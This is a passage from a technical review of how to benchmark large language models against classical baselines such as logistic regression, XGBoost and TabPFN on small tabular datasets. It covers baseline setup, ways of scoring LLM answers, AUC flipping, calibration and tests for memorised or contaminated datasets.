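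Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, examined several papers on predicting civil wars that had reported that complex models such as random forests far outperformed logistic regression. They traced this advantage to leakage, in which models receive information about the test data during training, for example when missing values are filled in using the training and test rows together. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression. The baseline was sound, but the errors inflated the complex models' results, which gave readers the same false impression as a weak baseline would, that logistic regression was obsolete.

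Neither audit shows how often LLM papers on tabular data make such mistakes, but both show that a published win over a standard method is weak evidence until someone has checked how the standard method was set up. This check matters most when the people who ran the baseline also invented the competing method, because they have an incentive to put more work into improving their own.

### Logistic regression on 44 small tables

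*PMLBmini* (Knauer, Grimm and Rodner, 2024) collects 44 two-class tables with 32 to 500 rows each. It compares logistic regression, a simple baseline set up properly, with two AutoML systems, which choose and combine models automatically, and two pretrained networks, TabPFN and HyperFast. The comparison does not include an LLM. Each method trained on two-thirds of a table and predicted the remaining third, three times, with a limit of one hour per run.

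Logistic regression matched or beat the best of the four competitors on 16% of the tables. It was within 1% of the best on 34%, within 2% on 48% and within 3% on 55%. The paper's claim that logistic regression performs similarly on 55% of the tables therefore allows a gap of up to 3%.

This is a demanding test for logistic regression, because it is compared with whichever of the four methods scored best on each table's test rows. Nobody could have known in advance which method that would be, and the highest of four noisy scores is partly luck. Logistic regression would score similarly to any single competitor more often. But it scored much lower on some tables. On a table of 163 glass samples, it reached 0.72, while the AutoML system AutoGluon reached 0.91 and default LightGBM reached 0.92. Logistic regression should not be the only baseline, because a linear model can't represent some patterns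 however well a researcher tunes it.

*PMLBmini* also provides an independent check on the leaf-size arithmetic. Knauer and colleagues ran LightGBM with its default settings and got exactly 0.50 on the six smallest tables, which have 32 to 57 rows. Two-thirds of the rows were used for training, so even the largest of these tables had only 38 training rows, and a split requires 40. The next smallest table has 83 rows, about 55 of them for training, and LightGBM reached 0.82 on it. Logistic regression reached 0.97 on two of the six smallest tables, one about bankruptcy and one about labour agreements.

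Default XGBoost also scored well below LightGBM in the same experiment on a table of 208 sonar readings, with an AUC of 0.71 against 0.91. There are similar gaps on many of the larger tables, where XGBoost's leaf limit should matter little. CatBoost, a third boosting library, did about as badly as XGBoost. One possible cause is that the script computed these AUCs from yes-or-no predictions instead of probabilities, which throws away most of the ranking. The paper doesn't discuss it. Until someone finds the cause, these scores are poor evidence that XGBoost is weak on small tables.

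*Squeezing Lemons with Hammers* (Knauer and Rodner, 2024), a companion paper on the same 44 tables, recommends trying logistic regression first and moving to complex methods only if the result isn't good enough. Knauer and Rodner looked for simple signs that a complex method would help. The number of rows was almost useless, with correlations between −0.09 and 0.08. The number of cases in the smaller class divided by the number of columns was a somewhat better guide, with correlations between −0.20 and −0.36. Within this range of sizes, a researcher can't tell from the row count alone which baseline will be strongest, so it makes sense to run several.

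### Building a strong baseline

For logistic regression, the first requirement is to put the columns on a common scale, because an L2 penalty acts on the size of the coefficients, which depends on the units. Suppose lactate has a coefficient of 0.5 when measured in mmol/L. In mg/dL, its values are about nine times larger, so a coefficient of 0.056 gives the same predictions, and the squared penalty is 81 times smaller. The penalty would therefore shrink lactate's effect much more in mmol/L than in mg/dL. Standardising each column, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, removes this dependence on units.

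The coding of categories can also weaken a baseline. Hegselmann and colleagues tried one-hot coding, which gives each category its own yes/no column, and ordinal coding, which numbers the categories 0, 1, 2 and so on, so that logistic regression treats occupation, for example, as a quantity. On Income with 16 rows, logistic regression reached 0.80 with one-hot coding and 0.58 with ordinal coding. They used the one-hot version as their baseline, and TabLLM led it by 4 points. Its lead over the ordinal version would have been 26 points.

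The strength of the penalty comes next. With very few rows it often pays to make it strong, and the mathematics explains why this is safer than it sounds. scikit-learn minimises the total loss multiplied by a constant $C$, plus half the sum of the squared coefficients, so a small $C$ means a strong penalty. At the minimum, the coefficients satisfy

$$\mathbf{w} = C\sum_{i}(y_i - p_i)\,\mathbf{x}_i$$

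As $C$ approaches zero, the coefficients shrink and every $p_i$ approaches the share of positives, $\bar p$. The sum then simplifies to

$$\mathbf{w} \approx C\,k\,\bar p(1-\bar p)\,(\mathbf{m}_+ - \mathbf{m}_-)$$

where $\mathbf{m}_+$ and $\mathbf{m}_-$ are the column averages of the positive and negative rows. Each column gets a weight in proportion to how far apart the two classes are on it. The coefficients are tiny, but their overall size doesn't affect the AUC. Even an extremely strong L2 penalty therefore leaves a reasonable classifier, one that adds up the columns on which the classes differ. A strong L1 penalty, which acts on the absolute values of the coefficients, sets them all to zero instead, and the AUC drops to 0.5. For tiny samples this makes L2 the safer choice.

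The results from the 44 tables support this. Knauer and colleagues tried four penalty strengths, and the strongest performed best on more than half of the tables. An even stronger penalty might have done better on those tables, so their logistic regression may not have performed as well as it could have.

But choosing the penalty from the k rows is unreliable. Knauer and Rodner point out that the smaller the sample, the more the selected strength varies from one sample to the next, and that tuning can make predictions worse than not tuning. One solution is to choose a fairly strong penalty in advance, based on other tables. Knauer and Rodner publish the best value for each of their 44 tables for this purpose. Such values carry over only if the columns are scaled the same way and the software defines the penalty the same way.

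A random forest is easier to set up. scikit-learn's version allows single-row leaves by default, so it can learn from four rows, and averaging many trees offsets much of the noise from these small leaves. A minimum of two or three rows per leaf smooths the scores further, but a minimum of ten, which would be harmless in a large table, can stop the trees from splitting. Very rare positives are still a problem. If one of ten rows is positive, about 35% of the bootstrap samples miss it, and the trees grown on those samples give every patient a probability of zero. Only the remaining trees affect the ranking, which is a reason to grow many trees.

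For XGBoost, the essential change is to set `min_child_weight` to zero or close to it. For LightGBM, the researcher has to lower the minimum number of rows per leaf and, for very small k, probably the minimum bin size as well. These limits also protect against overfitting, so the researcher should replace them with other safeguards, such as shallow trees, a small shrinkage factor and random subsets of columns. Random subsets of rows are less attractive when there are only a handful of rows. With two rows from each class, a random half contains only one class a third of the time.

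Researchers can catch most baseline failures by counting how many different scores each baseline gives to the test rows before looking at any AUC. If a baseline gives every row the same score, a comparison with it shows only that the LLM does better than guessing.

The list should also include a tabular foundation model. In the *TabLLM* results, TabPFN had the highest average of all the baselines at every size from 4 to 64 rows, without any tuning. Comparing an LLM with TabPFN also reveals more about the value of medical or economic knowledge than comparing it with XGBoost, because TabPFN is pretrained but ignores column names.

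TabPFN ranked significantly better than logistic regression on the 44 small tables, but its developers had used 45% of those tables while designing its synthetic pretraining data. When Knauer and colleagues removed the overlapping tables, they found no significant differences between any of the methods, although so few tables remained that they could easily have missed a real difference. HyperFast did not rank significantly better than logistic regression even on the full set.

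Both studies used the first generation of TabPFN, from 2022. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) reported that the second generation outperformed all earlier methods on tables with up to 10,000 rows. "Small" in that paper mostly means hundreds or thousands of rows, so the result does not show which method is best with 16. There are now newer versions, including TabPFN-3. A study that compares a 2026 LLM with the 2022 TabPFN gives the LLM a four-year advantage, while comparing T0 with TabPFN-3 would favor TabPFN.

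Finally, a baseline that hardly learns at all is also worth including. For accuracy, this baseline always predicts the majority class. Fine-tuned GPT-3 failed to beat it on the 29-row customer table in *LIFT*, and critics have also used it to re-examine TabuLa-8B. For AUC, always guessing the same class gives 0.5 by definition, so a better baseline ranks patients by a single column, picked in advance along with its direction. Intensive care doctors already know that higher lactate is worse in sepsis, so sorting patients by lactate requires no labelled rows. If an LLM with ten examples can't beat that ranking, its medical knowledge adds little beyond one well-known fact.

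### Defaults as ordinary practice

Default settings are a defensible baseline because most XGBoost users change little, so the comparison shows what they would gain by switching to an LLM. Defaults also leave the researcher no room to favour one side. In one of its tutorials, Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, recommends an XGBoost baseline with "reasonable default hyperparameters for fair comparison".

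This defence is fairly sound for tables with a few hundred rows. Default LightGBM had about the same median AUC as tuned logistic regression across the 44 tables of *PMLBmini*, despite its six failures. Below about 40 rows the defence fails, because the default model makes no use of the data and gives every patient the same risk. Most practitioners would notice this before deploying the model, look up the setting and find documentation that recommends lowering it for small tables.

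Boosting is also not the usual choice for a dozen patients. Knauer and Rodner note that medical statisticians have traditionally recommended much simpler models when data are scarce. If the aim is to reproduce what a hospital would otherwise do, penalised logistic regression is the more realistic baseline, and its default settings work much better on small samples. In scikit-learn, the loss is a sum over the rows while the penalty stays fixed, so the penalty has more influence when there are fewer rows.

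The defence doesn't apply to *TabLLM*, because Hegselmann and colleagues presented their tree baselines as tuned. Researchers can also repair the defaults without favouritism by using one set of values for all tables, as Huertas did, and choosing those values before seeing any results. Fitting a booster to 16 rows takes well under a second, so a paper can report results for both the default and the repaired versions to show how much of the LLM's lead depends on the difference.

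## Running the LLM and scoring its answers

The LLM's setup needs as much scrutiny as the baselines'. A model name such as "GPT-4o" leaves out what the prompt contained, whether the model could run code, and how its answer was converted into a score. Some of these choices change the AUC by several points, which is as large as many of the differences in performance that researchers debate.

The most basic choice is whether to fine-tune the LLM, as *BoostLLM* and *TabLLM* do, or use in-context learning. Results for one method don't carry over to the other. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) excludes *LIFT* and *TabLLM* from its claims because both rely on fine-tuning.

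In-context learning also requires a decision about which labelled rows go into the prompt. If a program searches 500 labelled rows for the 16 most similar to each test patient, the system uses 500 labelled rows, so k is 500, not 16. As a control for such systems, *Beyond the Vote* (2026) gives the same retrieved rows to the LLM and to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the labels of the most similar rows.

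Bigan and Dufour sent one test patient per call. Garnelo and Czarnecki instead sent Claude Opus 4.6 all the test rows at once and asked for a list of labels. This is much cheaper, because the training rows are sent only once, but the LLM then sees the other test rows, and each label it writes can influence the next. In practice the number of rows made little difference. On 11 tables, accuracy was 0.643 with the whole test set in one call, 0.634 with half and 0.631 with a quarter. They didn't go down to a single row per call. (Garnelo works for Fundamental, a company that develops a tabular foundation model, so she has a commercial interest in LLMs doing badly at this task.)

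### Reasoning and code

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but it isn't clear that this makes their answers more accurate. In *Large Language Models as Universal Predictors?*, Pavlidis, Perifanis and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-5 with a low and a high thinking budget on three small datasets. With the high budget, GPT-5 got one fewer answer right on the iris data, one more on the lupus data and two fewer on the bankruptcy data. The accuracies imply test sets of only about 30, 18 and 10 rows, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

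Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TopBench*, tested the same models with text alone and with the ability to run Python. Their questions describe a case in everyday language and ask for an outcome that isn't in the accompanying table. These are the accuracy scores for single predictions, some of which are numbers rather than categories:

| Model | Text only | With code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
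| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Instruct | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 0.44 | 0.57 |

Without code, the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Qwen3 did worse than the plain ones, and more than half of the Qwen3 reasoning runs got stuck in repetitive loops. With code, both reasoning versions did better than the plain ones.

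The effect of running code depended on how the LLM used it. DeepSeek trained a predictive model in over 60% of cases, while Qwen3 mostly filtered the table for similar records. LLMs that trained a model most often chose random forest or logistic regression. When the prompt named the column to predict and the type of task, Qwen3-Instruct's score with code rose from 0.43 to 0.56, so much of its trouble was recognising that the question called for a prediction. The text-only mode also had less data in some cases, because the LLM received a random selection of rows when a table was too long for the prompt, whereas code could read the whole file.

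If an LLM fits a random forest and reports its output, the benchmark no longer compares the LLM's own predictions with those of a random forest. Garnelo and Czarnecki therefore ban tools, arguing that anything built around the model "measures the harness". A practitioner may still want to know how well the whole system works. In *TabFM-Auto* (2026), a coding agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash had six hours to build predictors. It outperformed individual tuned boosted-tree models by training and blending LightGBM, CatBoost, random forests, linear models and neural networks. This shows that the agent is good at machine learning, but not that an LLM can itself predict from a patient's data better than XGBoost.

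A tool-using LLM should therefore be a separate entrant, and its natural competitors are AutoML systems such as AutoGluon. It should get the same k labelled rows as the other entrants and no internet access, since public tables are easy to download. The test labels need particular care, because an agent can try many models and keep the best. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DoctorAgents*, describe a team of LLM agents that write and repeatedly revise prediction code for small clinical datasets. By their description, the feedback to the agents after each revision includes performance on the test set. If the final scores come from those same test rows, the agents have tuned on them, and the scores will be too high.

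Agents also vary from run to run and sometimes fail to produce any predictions. *TML-Bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) ran ten models five times for each task and time limit, and reported the success rate alongside the median score. Dropping failed runs makes an agent look more reliable than it is.

### Four ways to score an answer

Calculating the AUC requires a score for every test row, and the most direct source is the probability the model assigns to each label. Bigan and Dufour took the probability of the label the model returned, multiplying the token probabilities if it had several tokens, and assigned the remainder to the other label. In the made-up sepsis example, this gives a score of 0.6, whereas dividing that label's probability by the combined probability of both labels gives 0.75. The two methods can rank patients differently if the probability of answers other than the two labels varies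 between patients. That probability was probably small in Bigan and Dufour's study, where every answer was one of the two permitted labels.

Not every provider reveals these probabilities, and they are less useful after step-by-step reasoning. Once a model has written that the patient will probably die, it is almost certain to answer "yes", so the probability of that answer no longer reflects how close the decision was.

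The alternative is to prompt the model for a probability. This works with any model, but if the answers are round numbers such as 70% or 80%, many patients will have the same predicted probability.

Repeated sampling avoids relying on the model's stated number. The researcher asks the same question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary, and uses the share of "yes" answers as the score. This takes ten times as many model calls as asking once and allows only 11 different scores. It also separates confident predictions poorly. If the model has a 97% chance of answering "yes" for one patient and a 99.9% chance for another, both patients will get ten out of ten about 73% of the time.

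The crudest option is to use the bare label, scoring "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of positives that the model labels positive, and specificity (Sp) is the share of negatives that it labels negative. In a random pair of one positive and one negative, the positive gets the higher score only if both labels are right, which has probability Se × Sp. The pair ties if both get the same label. Counting ties as half gives

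$$\text{AUC} = Se \cdot Sp + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[Se(1-Sp) + (1-Se)Sp\right] = \frac{Se + Sp}{2}$$

If the LLM returns only labels, its AUC equals its balanced accuracy, which measures performance at a single threshold. XGBoost's AUC also reflects how well it orders the patients on each side of that threshold.

In the earlier example, the graded scores for five patients gave an AUC of 0.75. If the model instead answers "yes" for every score above 0.5, it classifies both deaths correctly but only one of the three survivals, and the AUC drops to 0.67. With a cut-off of 0.65, it drops to 0.58. The loss can be large even with the best possible cut-off. If the scores of the positives and negatives follow two normal curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.80 from graded scores gets at most 0.72 from yes/no answers.

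*Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (Ding, 2026) compared bare labels with probabilities on ten classification tables. The main experiment scored two small models, GPT-4.1 nano and mini, on bare labels. Asking for a probability on the same rows, without labelled examples, raised the AUC by a median of 0.04 and helped on eight of the ten tables. Ding acknowledges that the main results therefore show trained models overtaking the LLM slightly too early.

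Asking the LLM for only a label works worst when one class is rare, because the model may then give every row the same label. In *LLMs on Tabular Data with Limited Semantics* (2026), a study of car retrofitting, Claude Sonnet 4 received a few labelled examples and predicted each row's label directly. A model used this way may have some ability to distinguish the more likely candidates, but if it gives every car the same label, its AUC is exactly 0.5.

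### Forward scoring and generation in TabLens

Grushina and colleagues compared two of these approaches in their benchmark, TabLens. In forward scoring, the program reads the probabilities of the two labels without letting the model write anything. In generation, the model writes its answer and a program extracts the label. The averages over 32 real tables are:

| Model | Generation, k = 0 | Forward, k = 0 | Generation, k = 64 | Forward, k = 64 |
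|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.623 | 0.532 | 0.696 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.698 | 0.653 | 0.777 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.714 | 0.701 | 0.789 | 0.776 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.668 | 0.655 | 0.751 | 0.746 |

Forward scoring was about 4.5 times faster without examples and 1.4 times faster with 64. Grushina and colleagues recommend it for all but the smallest model, with some reservations when the prompt has no examples. They left out GPT-4o-mini because its interface didn't provide the label probabilities they needed.

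These results are odd. The models were instructed to answer only 0 or 1, and an AUC computed from such answers should suffer from the bare-label handicap. Forward scoring should therefore have won, but it lost in seven of the eight comparisons. The paper states that its AUCs come from continuous scores but doesn't explain how a written 0 or 1 becomes a continuous score. One possible explanation for the results is that small models often begin their answers with something other than the two label tokens, which would make the probabilities of those tokens a poor guide to the eventual answer. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the table is weak evidence that generation ranks rows better than forward scoring.

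### Replacing an AUC below 0.5

TabLens also replaces every AUC below 0.5 with 1 − AUC. Grushina and colleagues argue, following Tom Fawcett's 2006 introduction to ROC analysis, that a ranking with an AUC of 0.3 contains information because reversing it gives 0.7. This is true, but nobody can know that the ranking needs reversing without looking at the test labels. A hospital that used the model without reversing its ranking would treat the wrong patients first.

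The rule also rewards luck. Suppose a model is useless and its AUC, $A$, varies normally around 0.5 with a standard deviation of $s$. Flipping the low values turns every deviation into a positive one, so the average rises by

$$E\,|A - 0.5| = s\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,s$$

With $s = 0.06$, the useless model averages an AUC of 0.55 after flipping. A model with a true AUC of 0.60 and the same variation gains only about 0.002 from flipping, because its score rarely falls below 0.5. Flipping therefore helps the weakest methods most and narrows the gaps between them and the better ones. The smallest table in TabLens has 51 rows, about 15 of them for testing. At that size, $s$ is around 0.15, and a useless model would average about 0.62.

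The size of the bonus depends on whether the flip comes before or after averaging. Averaging five independent AUCs first reduces $s$ from 0.06 to 0.027 and the bonus from 0.05 to 0.02. The paper doesn't state the order, but it describes the flip before it mentions averaging over five draws of labelled rows, which suggests that the flip comes first. Without labelled rows the order hardly matters, because the five runs are nearly identical and averaging removes little of the variation.

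The flip could also invalidate the paper's test of whether LLMs beat random guessing. Grushina and colleagues subtract 0.5 from a model's average AUC on each of 24 tables and apply a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences tend to be positive. They don't say whether they use the original or the flipped AUCs. If they flipped each AUC first, no difference can be negative, and even random guesses would pass the test with a p-value of about 0.00000006.

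It appears that the published LLM scores were flipped but some baseline scores were not. Of the paper's 126 zero-shot AUCs (k = 0) for directly prompted LLMs on individual tables, many are close to 0.5 but none is below it. TabPFN and CatBoost have several entries between 0.49 and 0.50 in the same tables. Flipping those few baseline scores would barely change them, but flipping only the LLM scores is unfair in principle.

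The labels in the synthetic tables come from random neural networks, and the zero-shot prompt contains neither column names nor a task description. Nothing in the prompt indicates which class is which, so the true average AUC should be 0.5. On the simplest tables, which have five columns, Qwen3-14B and GPT-4o-mini both averaged about 0.60. Flipping AUCs below 0.5 explains this well. A model that happens to give higher scores to rows with large numbers might get an AUC of 0.6 on one table and 0.4 on the next, and after the flip both count as 0.6.

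With 50 columns, such accidental matches are weaker, and the two models averaged 0.52 and 0.53. Grushina and colleagues interpret the decline as evidence of a complexity threshold, above which they recommend collecting labels rather than relying on zero-shot prompting. But flipping alone could produce the same decline on these synthetic tables.

The simplest solution is to report the original AUCs, including those below 0.5. If researchers want to allow reversal, they have to base the decision on the k training labels, as they would for any other setting.

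### Wording, format and repeat runs

Recent measurements suggest that the format of a row has little effect on average. In Ding's experiment, writing rows as natural sentences instead of lists of names and values changed the AUC by a median of 0.000. Garnelo and Czarnecki rounded numbers to one, four or eight decimal places and found no effect on accuracy, and Bigan and Dufour saw no loss when they removed the units. In TabLens, GPT-4o-mini did best on average with Markdown tables and Qwen3-14B with HTML, but for both models a plain list was the best format on more tables than any other. The format can still have a large effect on a single table, so a researcher shouldn't choose it by its test score.

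Telling the model what it is predicting matters more. In TabLens, adding a task description to a zero-shot prompt that already contained the column names raised the average AUC by 0.04 to 0.07 for the four larger models, but lowered it by 0.01 for the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B. Omitting the task description can therefore handicap an LLM about as much as bare labels do.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of the order of the labelled examples, which changed accuracy in the older models Perez and colleagues tested. Ten examples can be arranged in 3.6 million ways, so testing every order is impractical. Reshuffling the examples for each training draw at least includes this variation in the spread of the results. Running a few draws in several orders would show how large it is.

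Ding's study also shows how much results can vary when different people repeat an experiment. In it, 126 students followed the same notebook, and between 16 and 29 of them ran each configuration on each table. For classification, the standard deviation of the LLM's error (1 − AUC) was typically 13% of its mean, or about 0.05 at an average AUC of 0.65. This variation comes from differences in the students' code as well as randomness in the models, so it is a better measure of reproducibility than of any single cause.

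Running the same code again can give different answers. Zero-shot prompts in TabLens contain no labelled rows that could change between runs, yet the overall AUC varied with a standard deviation of about 0.01 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.03 for GLM-4.7 Flash. Qwen3-14B showed no measurable variation.

Hosted models pose a further problem because a provider can withdraw a model or update it under the same name. Bigan and Dufour handled this well by recording the exact snapshot of GPT-4o (`gpt-4o-2024-08-06`), the month of access (January 2026), the software version and the temperature (set to 0), which controls the randomness of the answers. For Llama, they gave the published checkpoint, which others can download and rerun. Saving the raw label probabilities for every test row is also worthwhile because it lets others recompute the AUC after the hosted model is withdrawn.

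### Recalibrating only the LLM

The extreme LLM probabilities in Bigan and Dufour's study did not harm the AUC but worsened the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). For a patient who survives after a predicted risk of death of 99%, the squared difference is 0.98. In the sepsis table, where 16% of patients died, predicting 16% for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.13. A model that is confidently wrong about one patient in five does worse, at about 0.2, even if it ranks patients well.

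Bigan and Dufour fitted a correction that maps the raw probabilities to more realistic ones, using leave-one-out predictions on the k training patients and no other labels. This brought the LLMs' Brier scores from very poor to about the level of the best classical methods.

Of the three types of correction tested, beta calibration worked best overall, although the corrected probabilities still varied a lot between training sets, as expected when a set of ten patients may contain only one death. Platt calibration pushed the probabilities into a narrow range, and on two of the three tables it led to worse treatment decisions than no correction. Isotonic calibration gave some patients equal scores, which slightly lowered the AUC.

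Bigan and Dufour recalibrated the LLMs but not the classical models, although that would have taken only seconds. They concede that the LLMs' lead in net benefit, which weighs correctly treated patients against unnecessary treatments, therefore doesn't prove that LLMs are better for deciding whom to treat. The classical models may be at a considerable disadvantage, because the extra weight on the rarer class makes logistic regression, random forest and LightGBM behave as if half the patients had the outcome. This weighting is reasonable for ranking patients, but it makes the raw probabilities a poor basis for treatment decisions. In the sepsis table, for example, it inflates the predicted risk of death.

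## Prior knowledge and memorised datasets

Suppose an LLM and a logistic regression get the same ten sepsis patients, and the LLM ranks new patients better. It may have learned more from the ten patients, or it may have known beforehand that high lactate is dangerous. A hospital gains either way. But a researcher who wants to predict how the LLM will do on a table with obscure column names has to know which explanation is right. Each question needs its own comparison:

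| The LLM gets | The classical model gets | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled rows with real names | Labelled rows | Which works better in practice? |
| Labelled rows with neutral codes | Labelled rows | Which learns better from the rows alone? |
| Labelled rows with real names | Labelled rows and the LLM's beliefs about the columns | Which makes better use of the same knowledge? |

The LLM's training text may also have contained the test patients and their outcomes. This is contamination, and the hospital gains nothing from it, because its next patients won't be in any training text.

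### Anonymised prompts

An anonymised prompt replaces the column names, units and task description with neutral codes. Bigan and Dufour removed this context in steps. For a patient with a lactate of 4.0, their prompts looked roughly like this:

| Prompt | The lactate value |
|---|---|
| Full context | Lactic acid: 4.0 mmol/L |
| Units removed | Lactic acid: 4.0 |
| Names permuted | Systolic blood pressure: 4.0 |
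| Names replaced | C11: 4.0 |
| No context | C11 is 1.67 |

In the first four versions, the instruction still describes a sepsis patient who "survives" or "dies". The last version describes a "sample" with outcome 0 or 1 and standardises the numbers using the training rows.

Without context, both LLMs fell to the level of the classical methods on all three tables, so their lead with 10 or 20 patients came from the context. They learned from the numbers alone about as well as the classical methods did, but this may overstate the LLMs' ability because the classical methods' tuning was unreliable with so few patients.

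Replacing only the column names reduced the LLMs' advantage on the sepsis and leukaemia tables, but had very little effect on the stomach cancer table. Most of that table's columns are categorical, and a value such as "T1a" is recognisable as a tumour stage without its column name. To anonymise such a table, a researcher has to replace the values with codes too.

Permuting the column names, which Hegselmann and colleagues also tried, hurt performance more than replacing them with neutral codes on sepsis, but less on leukaemia. Bigan and Dufour don't know why, and they tried only one permutation per table. Swapping the names of two columns that both rise with risk should do less harm than swapping them when one rises and the other falls, so a reliable test needs several random permutations.

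Grushina and colleagues varied the column names and the task description separately. With no labelled rows, the average AUCs on their 24 older tables were:

| Context in the prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.625 | 0.596 |
| Task description only | 0.641 | 0.660 |
| Column names only | 0.682 | 0.678 |
| Both | 0.728 | 0.733 |

The gap between full context and no context shrank as labelled rows were added, from 0.10 at k = 0 to 0.03 at k = 64 for GPT-4o-mini, and from 0.14 to 0.03 for Qwen3-14B. This fits the argument that background knowledge matters most when labels are scarce. The benchmark probably understates the gaps at k = 0, because it flips AUCs below 0.5, which helps the anonymised prompts most.

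A drop in performance when column names are anonymised doesn't prove that the LLM was using medical knowledge, because column names also help an LLM recognise a table it has memorised.

### Tables that LLMs know by heart

Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised public tables. Most such tables circulate as CSV files, which are plain text and can easily end up in training data. The researchers used four tests:

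- The header test supplies the first rows of the file and asks for the next ones word for word.
- The row completion test does the same from a random place in the file.
- The first token test asks only for the first token of the next row.
- The feature completion test supplies a row with one nearly unique value missing, such as a name or a measurement with many decimal places, and asks for that value.

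Both models reproduced the opening rows of all six tables that were public before 2021. GPT-4 could write out all of Iris and Wine, two classic teaching datasets. For Adult, the census table that Hegselmann and colleagues call Income, there was evidence of memorisation only for the opening rows. There was no evidence of memorisation for five tables that were not freely available before 2022.

To test whether memorisation raised scores, Bordt and colleagues put 20 labelled rows in the prompt and disguised the tables by altering a few irrelevant digits, rewording column names without changing their meaning, and rounding numbers. These changes would barely affect a model that had learned the general pattern. Accuracy fell by an average of 6 percentage points on the memorised tables but did not fall on the new ones.

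A language model can appear to forecast share prices far more accurately when its training data covers the test period. GPT-4 predicted the next day's NASDAQ index with a typical error of 0.07% in 2020, which its training data covered. In 2022, after the training data ended, its error was 1.30%, slightly worse than the 1.20% from repeating the previous day's value.

Bordt and colleagues also tested the models on standardised numbers without names. Both models did better than chance, but they needed more rows than traditional algorithms to do equally well, especially with many columns. The researchers conclude that much of the models' performance on new tables was due to world knowledge.

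The models are now old, but the logic of the tests still holds. Reproducing random values exactly is strong evidence that a model memorised them, but failing to do so proves little, because the prompt may not have brought out what the model stored.

### Searching the training data of TabuLa-8B

Outsiders can't directly check the training data of most LLMs. TabuLa-8B is an exception, because its developers published the roughly 4 million tables on which they fine-tuned it. They reported that it beat XGBoost and TabPFN by 5 to 15 percentage points with few labelled rows. They acknowledged that up to a third of the benchmark tables might appear in the training data, but expected this to have little effect.

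Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, re-evaluated the model on 165 of the benchmark's tables. On 65 of them (39.4%), it was no more accurate than always guessing the most common class. The results differed sharply by type of task:

| Task | Tables | Median gain over the most common class |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 64 | 2.5 points |
| Several classes | 55 | −0.3 points |
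| Quartile of a number, such as a price | 46 | 32.6 points |

Quartile tasks leave far more room for improvement because guessing the most common quartile is right only about a quarter of the time. Averaging all the tasks hid the weak results on ordinary classification.

These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show that the model ranked cases badly. Suppose 5% of patients have a stroke, and a model gives each of them a risk of 30% and everyone else a risk of 2%. With a 50% cutoff it never predicts a stroke, so it is no more accurate than the constant guess, yet its AUC is 1. The baseline also uses the most common class in the test set, which someone with only a few labelled rows might not know. The 39.4% is therefore a fair criticism only of the published accuracies.

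Gorla and Puduppully then searched the training data for the ten tables on which TabuLa-8B was most accurate, and found some form of contamination in eight. One of the eight is used to predict whether a woman is in paid work. All 753 of its rows were in the training data with their labels, and TabuLa-8B's accuracy on it was 99.6%. A search for identical text could have missed these rows because the column names differed slightly (`k618` in one version and `kids618` in the other).

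In another table, from the exercise company Peloton, the task is to predict the day of the week of a workout, and the columns include its date. The researchers found none of the Peloton records in the training data, so the table was clean by the usual standard. But when they searched for "2021-11-30" together with "Tuesday", they found 844 matches in unrelated tables, including records of transit delays in Toronto. They call this task leakage. The model could have memorised the answer without seeing the test row, or worked out the weekday from the date, and neither would show an ability to learn from labelled rows.

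They also fine-tuned the same base model, Llama 3 8B, on 50,000 general instructions that contained no tables. On 119 classification tables, average accuracy was 47.7% for the base model, 58.6% for this control and 63.5% for TabuLa-8B. Learning to follow instructions could therefore account for about two-thirds of TabuLa-8B's improvement over the base model. On quartile tasks that didn't involve share prices, a control trained on the answer format did as well as TabuLa-8B.

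The search covered only the best results, so it doesn't show how many of the other tables are uncontaminated. It also covered only one small fine-tuned model. For GPT-4o or Claude, whose training data are secret, researchers have to infer contamination from the model's answers.

### Hiding a class and other probes

Garnelo and Czarnecki removed every row of one class from the prompt and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to classify the removed rows. In the iris data, for example, the model might see labelled flowers of two species and have to classify flowers of the third. A method that learns only from the prompt cannot give the missing label, so all eight classical baselines scored zero. Claude recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for the iris and breast cancer tables, and to a large extent for the bank and wine tables. After this and other checks, the researchers kept 11 of their 19 datasets.

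The result does not directly show memorisation, although they describe it as direct evidence. A model could pass by using general knowledge that iris data usually contain a third species with larger petals, without having memorised any rows. In a two-class table, a model could assign the new rows to another class because they look unlike the labelled ones. The probe does show that the model used something beyond the labelled examples, which is a good reason to exclude a dataset from a study of learning from the prompt. In a study of practical usefulness, however, excluding datasets for this reason could remove the tables where legitimate knowledge helps most.

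Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, used multiple-choice questions instead. One type hides some values in a row and offers five ways to fill them in. The other shows five complete rows, only one of them real. They asked the same questions about altered copies of each table. In one copy, they sampled each column's values independently, which preserves how common each value is but destroys the links between columns. In another, they replaced names and categories with codes.

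Silvestri and colleagues tested seven LLMs on eight public tables and found contamination in four. They also ran Bordt and colleagues' tests on six models using the Adult dataset. Those tests detected nothing, with no correct answers in 250 attempts at completing a row, but the multiple-choice questions did suggest prior knowledge of the dataset.

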